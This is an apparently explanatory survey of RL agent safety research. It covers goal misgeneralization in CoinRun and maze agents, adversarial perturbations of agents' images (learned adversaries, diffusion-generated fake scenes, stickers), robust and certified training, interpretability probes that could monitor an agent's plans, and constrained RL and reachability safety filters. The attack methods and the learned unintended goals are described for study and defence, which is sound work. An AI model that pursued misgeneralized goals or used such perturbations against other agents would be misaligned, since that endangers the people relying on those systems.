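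The agent that followed its partner into penalties supports describing agents in terms of goals, since it would have been penalized less if it had lost its skill. Brown and Young's results also support this, because a single score per object predicted most of an agent's choices in pairs left out of the fitting. The case for goals is weaker in CoinRun, where "the agent's goal is to move right" predicts little more than "the agent moves right and avoids obstacles". A description in terms of goals can also be wrong. For example, an observer who concluded that the maze agents wanted yellow things would not have predicted that many of them would choose a green line.

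### How far the mazes carry

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the moved coin to illustrate how AI systems can learn unintended goals. The experiment is good evidence that this can happen, but poor evidence of how often it does. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to show the failure. The agent that followed its partner is an exception because it came from a project with a different purpose.

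The argument that identical rewards produce identical networks applies equally to robots and games. The measured thresholds and preferences probably don't carry over to robots, because they vary even between small mazes. Real camera images also rarely contain the pure colors that made some objects invisible to Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents.

A developer can test a robot's goal the way Langosco and colleagues tested CoinRun agents, for example by moving a lamp that always stood beside the exit in training. But such tests cover only the coincidences the developer has thought of, and a real building has many. The developer also has to repeat the tests after every retraining, since a new random seed alone can change which goal the robot learns.

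## Tests with deliberately altered images

An adversarial test searches for the change to an image that does the most damage to a particular policy. This change, called an adversarial perturbation, can be too small for a person to notice. In the tests described so far, researchers chose changes, such as a new background or a moved coin, without tailoring them to one network's weights.

### Why tiny changes add up

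DQN receives 28,224 brightness values. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of these values, the weights average 0.01 in size, and brightness runs from 0 to 1. Changing one value by a single brightness level, 1/255, moves the score by about 0.00004. But an attacker who knows the weights can raise every value with a positive weight by one level and lower every value with a negative weight by one level, so that every change raises the score. The total increase is 28,224 × 0.01/255, or about 1.1. In the earlier Pong example, the estimates for up, down and stay were 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, so a shift of 1.1 in one of them could easily change the action.

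Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.01 and a coin toss decides whether each of the 28,224 values goes up or down by 1/255, the typical shift is √28,224 × 0.01/255 = 0.0066. This is 168 times smaller than the shift when every change is chosen to push in the same direction. A policy that copes well with random camera noise may therefore still be very sensitive to deliberately chosen changes.

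DQN's network behaves like a single weighted sum as long as a change to the image is too small to switch any of its units on or off. In *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead blame networks' dependence on local gradients and the way nonlinear features amplify small changes. The weighted-sum calculation shows that the problem can arise without nonlinear features, though they may make it worse.

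According to *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), Huang and colleagues were the first to show systematically, in 2017, that slightly altering a reinforcement learning agent's observations can considerably reduce its score. They tested Atari agents trained with DQN and two other algorithms.

### The state-adversarial decision process

In 2020, Huan Zhang and colleagues defined the state-adversarial Markov decision process, which most later work uses. At each step, the environment is in state s, and an adversary replaces the agent's normal observation with one from an allowed set, usually all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a limit ε. The policy chooses its action from the altered image, but the reward and the next state depend on the real s, so a robot can still hit a wall that the adversary has hidden from it.

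Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, write the policy's value under attack as V^(π∘ν)(s), the expected return from state s when policy π receives observations altered by adversary ν. The strongest adversary minimizes this value. Robust training aims to find the policy with the highest value against its own strongest adversary.

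Zhang and colleagues proved that a policy that is best in this sense from every state may not exist. One difficulty is aliasing, which the adversary can create if the limit allows it to make a red light look green and a green light look red. A later version of the definition allows only alterations that leave the best action unchanged. The best ordinary policy then takes the same action on the altered image as on the original, so in theory it is both optimal and robust. Training may not find it, however.

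### Mistakes that compound

An image classifier that misreads a photograph gives one wrong answer, but an agent's wrong action also changes which situations it meets next. Suppose a walking robot receives a reward of 1 per step for up to 1,000 steps, and altered images make it fall with a probability of 1% at each step. It will stay up for about 100 steps on average, so its return falls by about 90%.

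The damage also depends on where the errors happen. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to cross a narrow bridge. The agent can lose nearly all the information in its observations on open ground and still recover, but the same loss on the bridge makes crossing virtually impossible.

An adversary can learn through reinforcement learning how to alter the images an agent receives. It observes the true state, chooses the alterations, and earns reward when the agent loses reward. It can therefore learn to steer a car gradually toward the edge of the road through a series of small steering errors. An attack that only maximizes the immediate change in the agent's action doesn't account for these later effects.

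Li and colleagues measured the difference on four simulated bodies controlled by PPO agents, which received exact measurements instead of images. The last column gives the lower of the average returns under two learned adversaries.

| Body | No attack | Random noise | Largest immediate change in action | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,923 | 1,763 | 79 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 4,628 | 4,507 | 336 |
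| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 4,463 | 918 | −213 |
| Ant | 5,381 | 5,329 | 1,768 | −3,107 |

The Walker2d policy lost only 3% of its return under the attack on immediate actions, but 93% under a learned adversary with the same limit on each change. A developer who tested it only with the weaker attacks would have called it robust.

### Smoothness penalties and adversarial training

A smoothness penalty trains the policy to act almost the same on all images within the allowed set:

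L = policy loss + λ · max D(π(o), π(o + δ))

Here δ is an allowed change to observation o, D measures the difference between the two choices of action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If D is the squared difference in steering angle, and the worst allowed change moves the angle from 4.2 to 9.2 degrees, the penalty is 25λ.

The penalty doesn't distinguish an attack from a real difference in the scene. If it covers changes of up to 15 brightness levels, and a person in dark clothes differs from the road by only 10, then it also covers the change that removes the person from the image. The penalty then pushes the policy to drive the same way whether or not the person is there.

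Adversarial training lets an adversary alter the observations while the policy learns. Schott and colleagues started from a trained HalfCheetah agent, which again observed exact measurements, and trained copies of it further against attacks of different sizes. Copies trained at one fixed size were robust mainly at that size, while training with random sizes gave broader protection.

One method trains agents against attacks whose size adapts to the situation. It aims to let the agent still earn at least the worst-case return plus a fraction α of the gap between that and the normal return. If the agent can earn 100 normally and 20 under the worst attack, then with α = 0.6 it must still be able to earn at least 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68. Attacks can therefore be strong in open ground but must be weak on a bridge. In an experiment with three training seeds per setting, agents trained with α = 0.6 did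 better than those trained with fixed or random attack sizes, both with and without attacks.

### Clean and attacked scores

Robust training often lowers an agent's clean score, which is its return when nobody is attacking. The table shows results from Li and colleagues, with the clean score first and then the lowest average return under six attacks. "Full adversarial training" uses the adversary that tries to minimize the return.

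| Body | Standard PPO | Full adversarial training | Smoothness penalty | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081; 79 | 2,101; 1,001 | 3,518; 1,286 | 3,684; 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662; 336 | 2,095; 1,270 | 4,875; 997 | 4,732; 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048; −213 | 1,412; 1,079 | 4,780; 1,443 | 4,837; 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381; −3,107 | 1,709; 1,648 | 5,367; 2,355 | 5,024; 2,825 |

Full adversarial training lowered the clean score by 32% to 72%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the search for a policy rather than to a conflict between robustness and clean performance. The strongest adversary lowers the return of fragile policies, including those that training would pass through on the way to a better one. Training then gets stuck at a policy that is robust but performs poorly. In a toy problem with two states and two actions, about a third of starting policies led to a policy of this kind.

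BARPO combines ordinary training with training against the adversary that most changes the policy's choice of action, because that adversary is easier to learn against. It has the highest worst-case return on all four bodies, and its clean scores are close to or above those of standard PPO. The smoothness penalty also reduces returns little or not at all when there is no attack, which supports the view that a large loss in clean performance isn't inevitable. But the results under attack vary widely between episodes, and a new attack could lower any of them.

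The percentage of return an agent loses under attack can be a misleading measure of robustness. On Ant, the agent trained with full adversarial training loses only 4% of its return under the worst attack, while the agent trained with the smoothness penalty loses 56%. Yet the agent with the smoothness penalty still earns more under its worst attack than the other agent earns with no attack.

### Certified lower bounds on return

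A policy that withstands six attacks in testing may still fail against a seventh. A certified lower bound is a proven minimum for the policy's expected return under every alteration in the allowed set, including ones nobody has tried.

*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) reviews several ways to obtain guarantees. CARRL calculates a range for each Q value over all allowed observations and picks the action with the highest minimum. If braking is worth between 0.4 and 0.6 and driving on between 0.2 and 0.9, it brakes. CROP can use the gap between the two highest Q values to certify that a single action won't change.

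Other methods certify the whole return by adding random noise to every observation before the policy receives it. If the noise is large compared with the attacker's change, the policy receives nearly the same mixture of noisy observations with or without the attack. For bell-shaped noise with standard deviation σ and an alteration of size ε, the two mixtures differ by at most

2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below x. If ε equals σ, the difference is 0.38. If returns lie between 0 and 100 and the noisy policy averages 90 without an attack, it must therefore average at least 90 − 38 = 52 with one. Kumar and colleagues proved in 2021 that this approach can cover a whole episode, provided that ε limits the combined size of all the alterations in it.

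That condition makes the method hard to use with images. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of its squared changes. Changing 28,224 values by 1/255 each gives 168/255 = 0.66. Doing so at each of 1,000 steps gives √1,000 × 0.66, or about 21. To keep the difference at 0.38, σ would also have to be about 21. Pixel values range only from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so that much noise would hide any picture.

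Li and colleagues tested their own certificates on small problems without images, such as Lunar Lander and balancing a pole. Their method can certify a measure that gives more weight to bad episodes:

(1/β) · log E[exp(β · return)], with β below zero

With β = −0.2, a policy that always earns 10 gets a score of 10. A policy that earns 0 or 20 with equal probability has the same average but gets a score of 3.4. Training with a measure like this generally raised the certified bounds, even for the ordinary average return. In Lunar Lander, however, the bounds improved as β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and worsened at −0.8.

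A machine maintenance problem suggests why. A cautious policy repairs the machine early, so it often makes the same decision even when an altered reading understates the wear. A policy that is too cautious adds the cost of repairs the machine doesn't need.

### Defenses that do more harm than the attack

Some defenses clean up a policy's observations without changing the policy. Mohan and colleagues tested such defenses in 192 combinations of agent, attack and defense on Lunar Lander and a highway driving task. Each observation was a set of 8 or 25 numbers. They averaged each agent's return over several attack strengths and divided that average by its return on unaltered observations, so a score of 1 means no loss.

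Averaging the last three observations was the most reliable defense on Lunar Lander. It raised the score of an agent trained with SAC from 0.59 to 0.75 under the attack that lowered its score most. But on the highway, where attacks barely affected the SAC agent, the same averaging cut its score from about 1.00 to 0.54, because a car that averages its recent observations reacts late.

A detector that replaced each observation it flagged with the last unflagged one did even more harm. Under one attack on Lunar Lander, a DQN agent scored 0.79 without the detector and −2.02 with it. Mohan and colleagues conclude that a defense needs to be tested both with and without an attack.

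The highway PPO agent scored exactly 1.000 in every combination of attack and defense. A policy that takes the same action whatever it observes would also get this result, so the scores alone are not proof of robustness.

### Attacks on world models

An agent with a world model has more internal parts that an altered image can disturb. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked four Dreamer-type agents through their image inputs on 20 simulated tasks, with full access to each network. They aimed at five targets and recorded which one led to the lowest score for each of the 80 agent-task pairs.

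| Target of the attack | Intended effect | Most damaging in |
|---|---|---|
| Value estimate | make the situation appear worthless | 32 pairs |
| Randomness of the policy | make the choice of action less certain | 28 pairs |
| Choice of action | move it away from the normal choice | 12 pairs |
| Latent vector and memory | move them away from their normal values | 4 pairs |
| Encoder and dynamics predictor | make them disagree | 4 pairs |

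The table ranks targets by damage and doesn't show which part of the model fails first. The result for value estimates is surprising, because a trained Dreamer agent chooses actions without using its critic. A likely explanation is that the actor and the critic take the same latent vector and memory as input, so an image that makes the critic's value estimate very low also leads the actor to choose worse actions.

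Even the attack aimed at the last target in the table did a lot of damage. Averaged over attack strengths, the original Dreamer agent scored 80% of the maximum on the Control Suite under random noise, but 40% under this attack. However, some of these alterations would be visible. Some tests allowed changes of 0.12, which is about 31 brightness levels if brightness runs from 0 to 1.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the timing of the attacks on four tasks. Under the attack on the encoder and dynamics predictor, the Dreamer agent scored 0.59 when they altered every frame, 0.75 when they altered the first half of the episode and 0.80 when they altered the second half. They attribute the extra harm from early attacks to errors that persist in the agent's memory. Some of that harm could also arise because the robot was in a worse position when the attack stopped. Resetting the memory at that moment,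 without moving the robot, would help separate the two causes.

Simple image filters recovered some of the lost performance, but less when the attacker took the filter into account. They helped least on the pole-balancing task, probably because they blur the thin pole that the agent has to track.

### Alterations that change what the image means

The largest change to any single pixel is a poor measure of how much an image's meaning changes. A limit of 15 brightness levels per pixel forbids erasing the four-pixel white ball from the earlier example, because those pixels would change by the full brightness range. But it allows noise across the whole screen that leaves every object visible.

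Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that recent defenses look strong mainly because earlier attacks rarely changed the meaning of the image. Their attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model (a type of image generator) to produce realistic pictures of a different situation. One version keeps most of the real scene but can, for example, remove a pedestrian. The other shows a continuous imaginary scene, such as one in which the car has already passed the crosswalk.

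These attacks were tested on DP-DQN, an agent that uses a diffusion model to remove perturbations. The agent played Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road. An undefended DQN agent scores 34.1 in Freeway when it is not attacked.

| Alteration | Score | Actions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of up to 1 brightness level | 30.0 | 3.5% |
| Noise of up to 15 brightness levels | 29.0 | 3.2% |
| Rotation by 1 degree | 27.2 | 26.9% |
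| SHIFT, real scene with changes | 21.8 | 22.8% |
| SHIFT, imaginary scene | 10.6 | 51.4% |

The rotation changed more actions than the first version of SHIFT but lowered the score less, so the share of changed actions is a poor guide to the harm. Images altered by that version of SHIFT were closer to the originals than images with 15 levels of noise, scoring 0.999 and 0.746 respectively on a standard measure of similarity where 1 means identical.

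Under the imaginary scene, every defended agent tested in Pong lost by about 21 points, the largest possible margin. These scores don't necessarily show a flaw in the policies. If an attacker removes the pedestrian perfectly, driving on is the right response to the image the policy receives, so a smoother policy can't solve this problem. Sun and colleagues note that a single true image would expose the imaginary scene, and that an object that vanishes abruptly conflicts with the images before it. As with other cases of aliasing, memory or another sensor could therefore help, unless the attacker controls that too.

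### When the attacker can't control every pixel

SHIFT requires an attacker who knows the policy and its defenses, receives the true state in real time and can replace the agent's images. Few attackers could do all this to a real robot, and those who could might find it easier to take over the motors. The attacks' effect also depends on how often they alter the images. When Zhang and colleagues used the attack on the encoder and dynamics predictor to alter only one frame in four, the Dreamer agent still scored 0.95.

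Keeping an agent's weights secret gives weaker protection. On a task where a two-joint arm reaches for a target, Zhang and colleagues made alterations using one agent and tested them on the others. Averaged over attack strengths, the other agents scored 55% to 77% below the maximum, depending on which agent was used to make the alterations. All four agents had similar structures and the same training budget, though, so an attacker who knew less about the agent under attack might do worse.

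An attacker could also put a sticker in the scene. A sticker affects few pixels but can change each of them a lot. In an 84 by 84 image, a sticker of 8 by 8 pixels covers 256 of the 28,224 values across four frames. If it changes each by 0.5 in the most harmful direction, the weighted sum from the start of this section moves by 256 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 1.28, more than the 1.1 from changing every value slightly. A real sticker would usually move the sum less, because it can't show a different pattern in each frame and its appearance changes with the light and the viewing angle.

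Images can change in harmful ways without an attacker, for example when a loose bracket tilts the camera. In Freeway, rotating the image by one degree hurt DP-DQN more than optimized noise did, and shifting the image slightly lowered its score to 26.8. Training with random shifts might reduce that weakness, but Sun and colleagues' comparison focused on a defense against noise and covered only one game.

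## Looking inside trained networks

Behavioral tests won't show that a robot is heading for the green lamp instead of the exit until someone moves the lamp. But its network already contains the computation that steers it toward the lamp, and if researchers can find that computation, they can predict the failure without moving the lamp.

Researchers inspect a network by reading the numbers inside it or by changing them. For example, they might find that a number rises whenever a lamp is in view, then change that number to test whether the agent's behavior depends on it.

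### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. One way to make a map for a policy is to blur a small patch of the image, run the network again and measure how much its action scores change, repeating for patches all over the image. Suppose a Pong network scores up, down and stay at 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1. Blurring the ball changes the scores to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1, so the squared changes add up to 1.2² + 0.4² = 1.6. If blurring a patch of background changes one score by 0.1, the total is 0.01, and the map is 160 times as bright at the ball as at that patch. Other methods hide whole objects or use gradients to calculate how sensitive the scores are to each pixel.

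*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behavior, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

The researchers then tested three such explanations in Breakout and Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. They used versions of the games that let them move objects directly, so the game could draw every altered scene. Blurring, by contrast, produces images the agent would never encounter in play.

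In Breakout, the map was bright around a tunnel in the bricks, which suggests that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. The researchers tested this by moving the tunnel, expecting the bright area to move with it. Instead, the brightness around the tunnel depended on its position, and mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle together did not produce a mirrored map. This is evidence against the agent having learned to aim at tunnels in general. However, the researchers compared only the maps and did not measure whether the agent sent the ball toward the moved tunnel.

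In Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright in the maps as the agent's character. The researchers changed the displayed number in four ways, such as freezing it or replacing it with random values. The agent's reward fell by different amounts, but the score's brightness stayed nearly the same. The map correctly showed that the agent used the score, but didn't show how. The third explanation was that enemies became brighter as they approached because the agent had learned to avoid them. When the researchers moved enemies closer or farther away, the correlation between distance and brightness was close to zero (between −0.06 and 0.04).

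Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring ideas about an agent but not for explaining its behavior. The earlier Sonic study used them well, because its researchers noticed that the timer was bright in the maps and then covered the scoreboard to test whether it mattered. In a later study using saliency maps, Trumpp and colleagues report that their Procgen policies responded to smaller, more relevant parts of the image at higher resolutions. They suggest that this explains the higher scores, but the maps alone are not enough to establish that.

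### Blinding a CoinRun agent

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, went further by editing a network to check their explanation of it. They trained a CoinRun agent with PPO for about 2 billion steps and studied the third of its five convolutional layers. To find out which of the layer's outputs mattered, they divided the critic's value estimate among them. If a is the list of outputs and F(a) is the value estimate that the rest of the network computes from them, each output's share is

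aᵢ · (average slope of F with respect to aᵢ, as all outputs grow together from zero to a)

The shares add up to F(a) − F(0). Suppose F multiplies two outputs, 2 and 3, so F = 6. On the way from zero, the average slopes are 1.5 and 1, so each output's share is 3. Using only the slopes at the end point would give each output a share of 6, for a total of 12, twice the value to be explained.

The researchers then grouped outputs that tended to contribute together, and looked at the game images in which each group was most active. One group responded to buzzsaws, one to coins and one to enemies moving left. These groups also helped explain mistakes. In one frame, the estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin.

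To test the features, the researchers edited the next layer's weights so that the layer ignored one feature. They ran each network on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent had hit when it failed. In the last row, the network is unedited but the buzzsaws are invisible.

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
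| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The first edit made buzzsaw failures 34 times as common and left other failures almost unchanged, which is strong evidence that the feature helped the agent avoid buzzsaws. But the edit caused only about 39% as many extra failures as making the buzzsaws invisible did, so the network must have had other ways to detect them. Repeating the procedure raised that figure to at most about 50% without harming other skills. An inspector who removes the only known detector for an object can't assume that the network no longer responds to that object.

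The method also worked poorly on networks trained on few levels. Two researchers judged whether the networks' features made sense. On average, they accepted about 20% of the features in networks trained on 100 levels and 84% in those trained on 100,000. The networks trained on 100 levels completed about 63% of new levels, compared with about 99% for those trained on 100,000. The ratings were subjective, and the raters could partly guess which network they were looking at. But if the pattern holds, the networks most likely to fail in new situations are also the hardest to inspect.

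### Moving the cheese inside the network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines one of the maze agents that had learned to head for the corner where the cheese used to be. A layer partway through the network produces 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. By inspecting them, the researchers found 11 channels that were active at the position of the cheese.

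They tested this by replacing the numbers in those channels with numbers from a different maze. If the channels convey only the position of the cheese, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, they checked the agent's most likely action at the square where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the corner. The swap changed that action in 40% of cases when the cheese was in different places, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly conveyed the position of the cheese, but also something else that affected the agent's choices.

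The researchers then set a single number in one channel to 5.5 and left the layer's other 32,767 numbers unchanged. The agent often went to the corresponding place in the maze, even when the real cheese was elsewhere. To measure this effect, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the path to it. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this mean averaged 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. On a path of ten moves, 0.647 gives a 0.647¹⁰ = 1.3% chance of making every move correctly the first time, although the agent may still arrive after some wrong turns. Real cheese attracted the agent more strongly than any of the edits, so the network had other ways of tracking it.

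Another edit used a steering vector, a list of numbers that researchers add to or subtract from a layer's outputs. Mini and colleagues computed the vector by recording the layer's outputs in the same maze with and without cheese and taking the difference. Subtracting the vector made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect, so the vector didn't simply control how strongly the agent pursued cheese. In most of the mazes they show, subtracting it had the same effect as hiding the cheese. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position.

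### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside an agent that plays this game without a separate world model. The memory of the agent's recurrent network contains 32 numbers per layer for each square of the 8 by 8 board.

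The researchers trained linear probes to predict from those 32 numbers whether the agent would later push a box off the square, and in which direction. With five possible answers (up, down, left, right or never), each probe has only 160 weights, so it can compute little of the answer itself. The probes did far better than similar probes given the raw board, which means the network had already computed much of the answer.

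Together, the predictions form a route for each box. In some levels, the researchers watched the network start with a short route, drop it because it was blocked, and build a longer one. Changing the numbers that encode a plan could make the agent form and carry out a different plan, which is evidence that the agent uses its plans to choose moves.

A monitor could use such probes to flag a harmful plan before the agent acts on it. But this agent was unusually easy to interpret. It received the board as symbols rather than an image, and its memory had the same layout as the board, so the researchers knew where to look for each square. A robot's camera image has no such grid to guide the search.

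### Steering robot policies

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) applied similar edits to vision-language-action models (VLAs). Because these models retain the vocabulary of the language model they came from, the researchers could label an internal unit by the words its output made more likely. They collected units associated with words such as "fast" or "slow" and fixed their activity at a chosen level while the robot moved.

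In simulation, they ran the VLA OpenVLA on ten household tasks, ten times per task for each setting. With the "fast" units fixed, the arm moved 28% farther on average than with the "slow" units fixed. The effect ranged from almost nothing to very large across settings. So the units can influence movement, but a safety control would need a predictable effect on speed, and the robot would still have to complete its task without dropping or hitting anything.

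Recent work often uses sparse autoencoders, networks that split a layer's activity into a few interpretable features at a time, as *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) describes them. They learn by reconstructing that activity, and a good reconstruction score is not enough to show that the features include what the robot acts on. World models that lose the ball in Pong can have the same weakness. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) cites a study of five VLAs by Grant and colleagues in which averaging activity across the input destroyed information needed for action, even though the reconstructions were accurate.

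### Policies designed to be readable

An alternative is to build a readable policy from the start. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to an action. A tree for CoinRun might check for a pit ahead, then output "jump" if there is one and "move right" if there isn't. People could see from the questions that this policy ignores the coin, without having to move the coin and test it.

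In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, Marton (2026) trains decision trees directly by reinforcement learning. This avoids the performance loss that can occur when developers first train a neural network and then fit a tree to its behavior. The thesis includes a case study that uses these trees to detect goal misgeneralization. However, Marton acknowledges that tree-based models struggle with images. A standard tree compares one input with a threshold at each step. In a 64-by-64 color image, that input is one of 12,288 brightness values, such as the red value of a single pixel, so a reader learns almost nothing from each comparison.

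A concept bottleneck can give the policy more meaningful inputs. One network turns the image into a short list of named facts, such as whether a person is nearby, and the policy receives only that list. A reviewer can then notice that the list leaves out something important, such as whether the floor is wet. However, the policy can't respond to anything missing from the list. With five yes-or-no facts, it can distinguish at most 2⁵ = 32 situations. A decision tree at most five yes-or-no questions deep has the same limit. If each of its 32 end points gives one steering angle, evenly spaced over 60 degrees, neighboring angles are almost 2 degrees apart, and no end points remain for controlling speed.

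Developers can also make an ordinary network easier to interpret without restricting it this much. Hilton and colleagues used 5 convolutional layers instead of 12, which concentrated the object detectors in one layer. They report no noticeable loss of performance, although this seemed to require larger training batches.

### Readable features that don't drive behavior

The CoinRun analysis found a clear coin feature that raised the critic's value estimate. The moved-coin researchers ran the same published network on their altered levels, and it generally ignored the coin, as their own agents had. The coin feature could therefore easily have misled a reader into thinking that the agent was pursuing coins. The critic may respond to a feature that the actor doesn't use, or the feature may work only when the coin is in its usual place.

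Inspection can miss rare hazards too. Hilton and colleagues identified their features from a few thousand game images. If a hazard appears in one of every 10,000 images, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 26% chance of including it. Developers could add images of known hazards to the sample, but somebody would again have to think of those hazards first.

Developers also have to recheck edits for each new network. Retraining with a different random seed can change which channel tracks an object, so setting the same number to 5.5 might do nothing or affect something else. Even in the same network and the same kind of maze, the cheese vector stopped working when the cheese was moved a few squares. A robot's developer would have to show that an edit still works when the camera, the lighting and the position of the hazard all change.

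## Experiments on keeping image-based agents within safety limits

Developers can limit what a policy does without understanding the network behind it. They can train the agent with a separate score for harm, or leave the policy unchanged and add a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces it if it could lead to a failure. In image-based agents, both methods usually work from a latent vector, so they can respond to a hazard only if the encoder has preserved information about it.

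### Training with a budget for harm

In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent receives a cost c at each step as well as a reward r. The cost might be 1 if the robot is touching an obstacle and 0 if it isn't. The aim is to maximize

E[r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …] while keeping E[c₀ + γ·c₁ + γ²·c₂ + …] ≤ d

where E is the average over many episodes and d is a budget that the designer chooses.

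The designer could instead subtract a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward, but the right multiple is hard to guess. If it is too small, the agent will accept collisions to finish sooner. If it is too large, the agent may learn to stand still. The Lagrangian method adjusts the multiple during training. This number, the Lagrange multiplier η, changes after each batch of experience:

η ← max(0, η + α·(average cost − d))

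If the budget is 0.2 and the step size α is 0.05, an average cost of 0.6 raises the multiplier η by 0.05 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.02. The multiplier rises while the agent is over budget and falls when it is under.

*SafeDreamer* (2023) combines this method with planning in a world model. Its test tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium, a simulated benchmark in which, for example, a car has to reach a goal while avoiding hazardous areas. The paper claims to be the first to achieve nearly zero final cost on this benchmark from images alone. An agent that learns by trial and error usually runs into hazards before it learns to avoid them, so it can commit many violations during training even if its final cost is low. *SafeDreamer* also trains separately for each task, so the agent would have to repeat this trial and error for every new one.

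*SafeDojo* (2026) moves the trial and error into a world model. It starts with a vision-language-action model that has learned from collision-free demonstrations. From one starting image, the policy proposes 16 action sequences, and a video model predicts what each would lead to. One network scores the predicted frames for success at the task, and another estimates the probability of touching an obstacle at each step. The algorithm then measures how far each sequence's reward and cost are above or below the average of the 16, in standard deviations, and combines the two:

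combined score = reward score − η · cost score

A sequence that finishes the task quickly but brushes an obstacle might have a reward score of 1.0 and a cost score of 1.5. Training makes this sequence more likely when η = 0.2, because its combined score is 0.7, but less likely when η = 1, because the combined score falls to −0.5. If all 16 sequences have the same cost, every cost score is zero, and raising η changes nothing.

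The examples of unsafe contact all come from a simulator, with 750 recordings of collisions for each group of four tasks. In simulated tests with obstacles near the target object, as in training, the method completed 8.25 percentage points more episodes without a collision than the best alternative. When the obstacles were instead along the arm's path, where it hadn't been trained to handle them, it was only competitive with the best method that used no world model. On five tasks with a real arm, it had the highest average rate of collision-free success.

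The contact estimator takes its input from the same world model that makes the predictions. Wang and colleagues warn that shared representations and data can cause several parts of such a system to fail together. If the world model fails to track a thin glass, the predicted arm may pass straight through it, and the estimator may detect no contact.

### What an average cost permits

Like the guarantees about expected return discussed earlier, a limit on average cost doesn't rule out individual accidents. If each collision has a cost of 1, the budget is 0.1 per episode and there is no discount, a policy can stay within budget by colliding once in every ten episodes, or ten times in one episode out of a hundred. With discounting, later accidents count for less. At γ = 0.99, a collision at step 300 adds only 0.05 to the total.

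*SafeDojo* calculates a sequence's cost as the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, with a budget of 0.2. If a sequence is certain to hit something for three steps and carries no other risk, its cost is 3/16, or about 0.19. This is within budget, even though a hard blow could last fewer than three steps.

Setting the budget to zero creates a different problem. The multiplier could never fall, because costs are never negative, and it would keep growing, because predicted contact probabilities are rarely exactly zero. Eventually, avoiding cost would outweigh the task completely.

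### When failure becomes unavoidable

A safety filter that refuses only the actions that lead directly to a failure acts too late. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, give the example of a robot arm picking up an open bag of candy. Once the arm has yanked the bottom of the bag up too quickly, the candy will spill even if the arm then slows down or turns the bag, so the filter has to intervene before then.

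They locate this point with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory. It gives each latent vector z a safety value V that satisfies the safety Bellman equation:

V(z) = (1 − γ)·m(z) + γ·min{ m(z), max over a of V(f(z, a)) }

Here m(z) is the margin, which is negative if z is a failure and positive otherwise. The function f(z, a) is the world model's prediction of the next latent vector after action a. With γ = 1, V(z) is the lowest margin the robot will ever reach if it always takes the safest action. If V(z) is negative, the robot can no longer avoid failure.

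Suppose that γ = 1 and the robot is in state A, which has a margin of 0.8. It can move to B or to D. B has a margin of 0.3, but whatever the robot does there, it ends up in a failure with a margin of −0.2. D has a margin of 0.5, and the robot can stay there. The values are

V(B) = min{0.3, −0.2} = −0.2

V(D) = 0.5

V(A) = min{0.8, max(−0.2, 0.5)} = 0.5

The filter refuses the move to B, although B itself is not a failure, and allows the move to D.

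Now suppose the encoder gives B and D the same latent vector, where the margin is 0.4. If most of the recordings with that vector came from D, the world model may predict that the robot can stay where it is. The shared value is then 0.4, and the filter allows the fatal move to B. If the model predicts failure instead, the shared value is −0.2, and the filter refuses the safe move to D as well.

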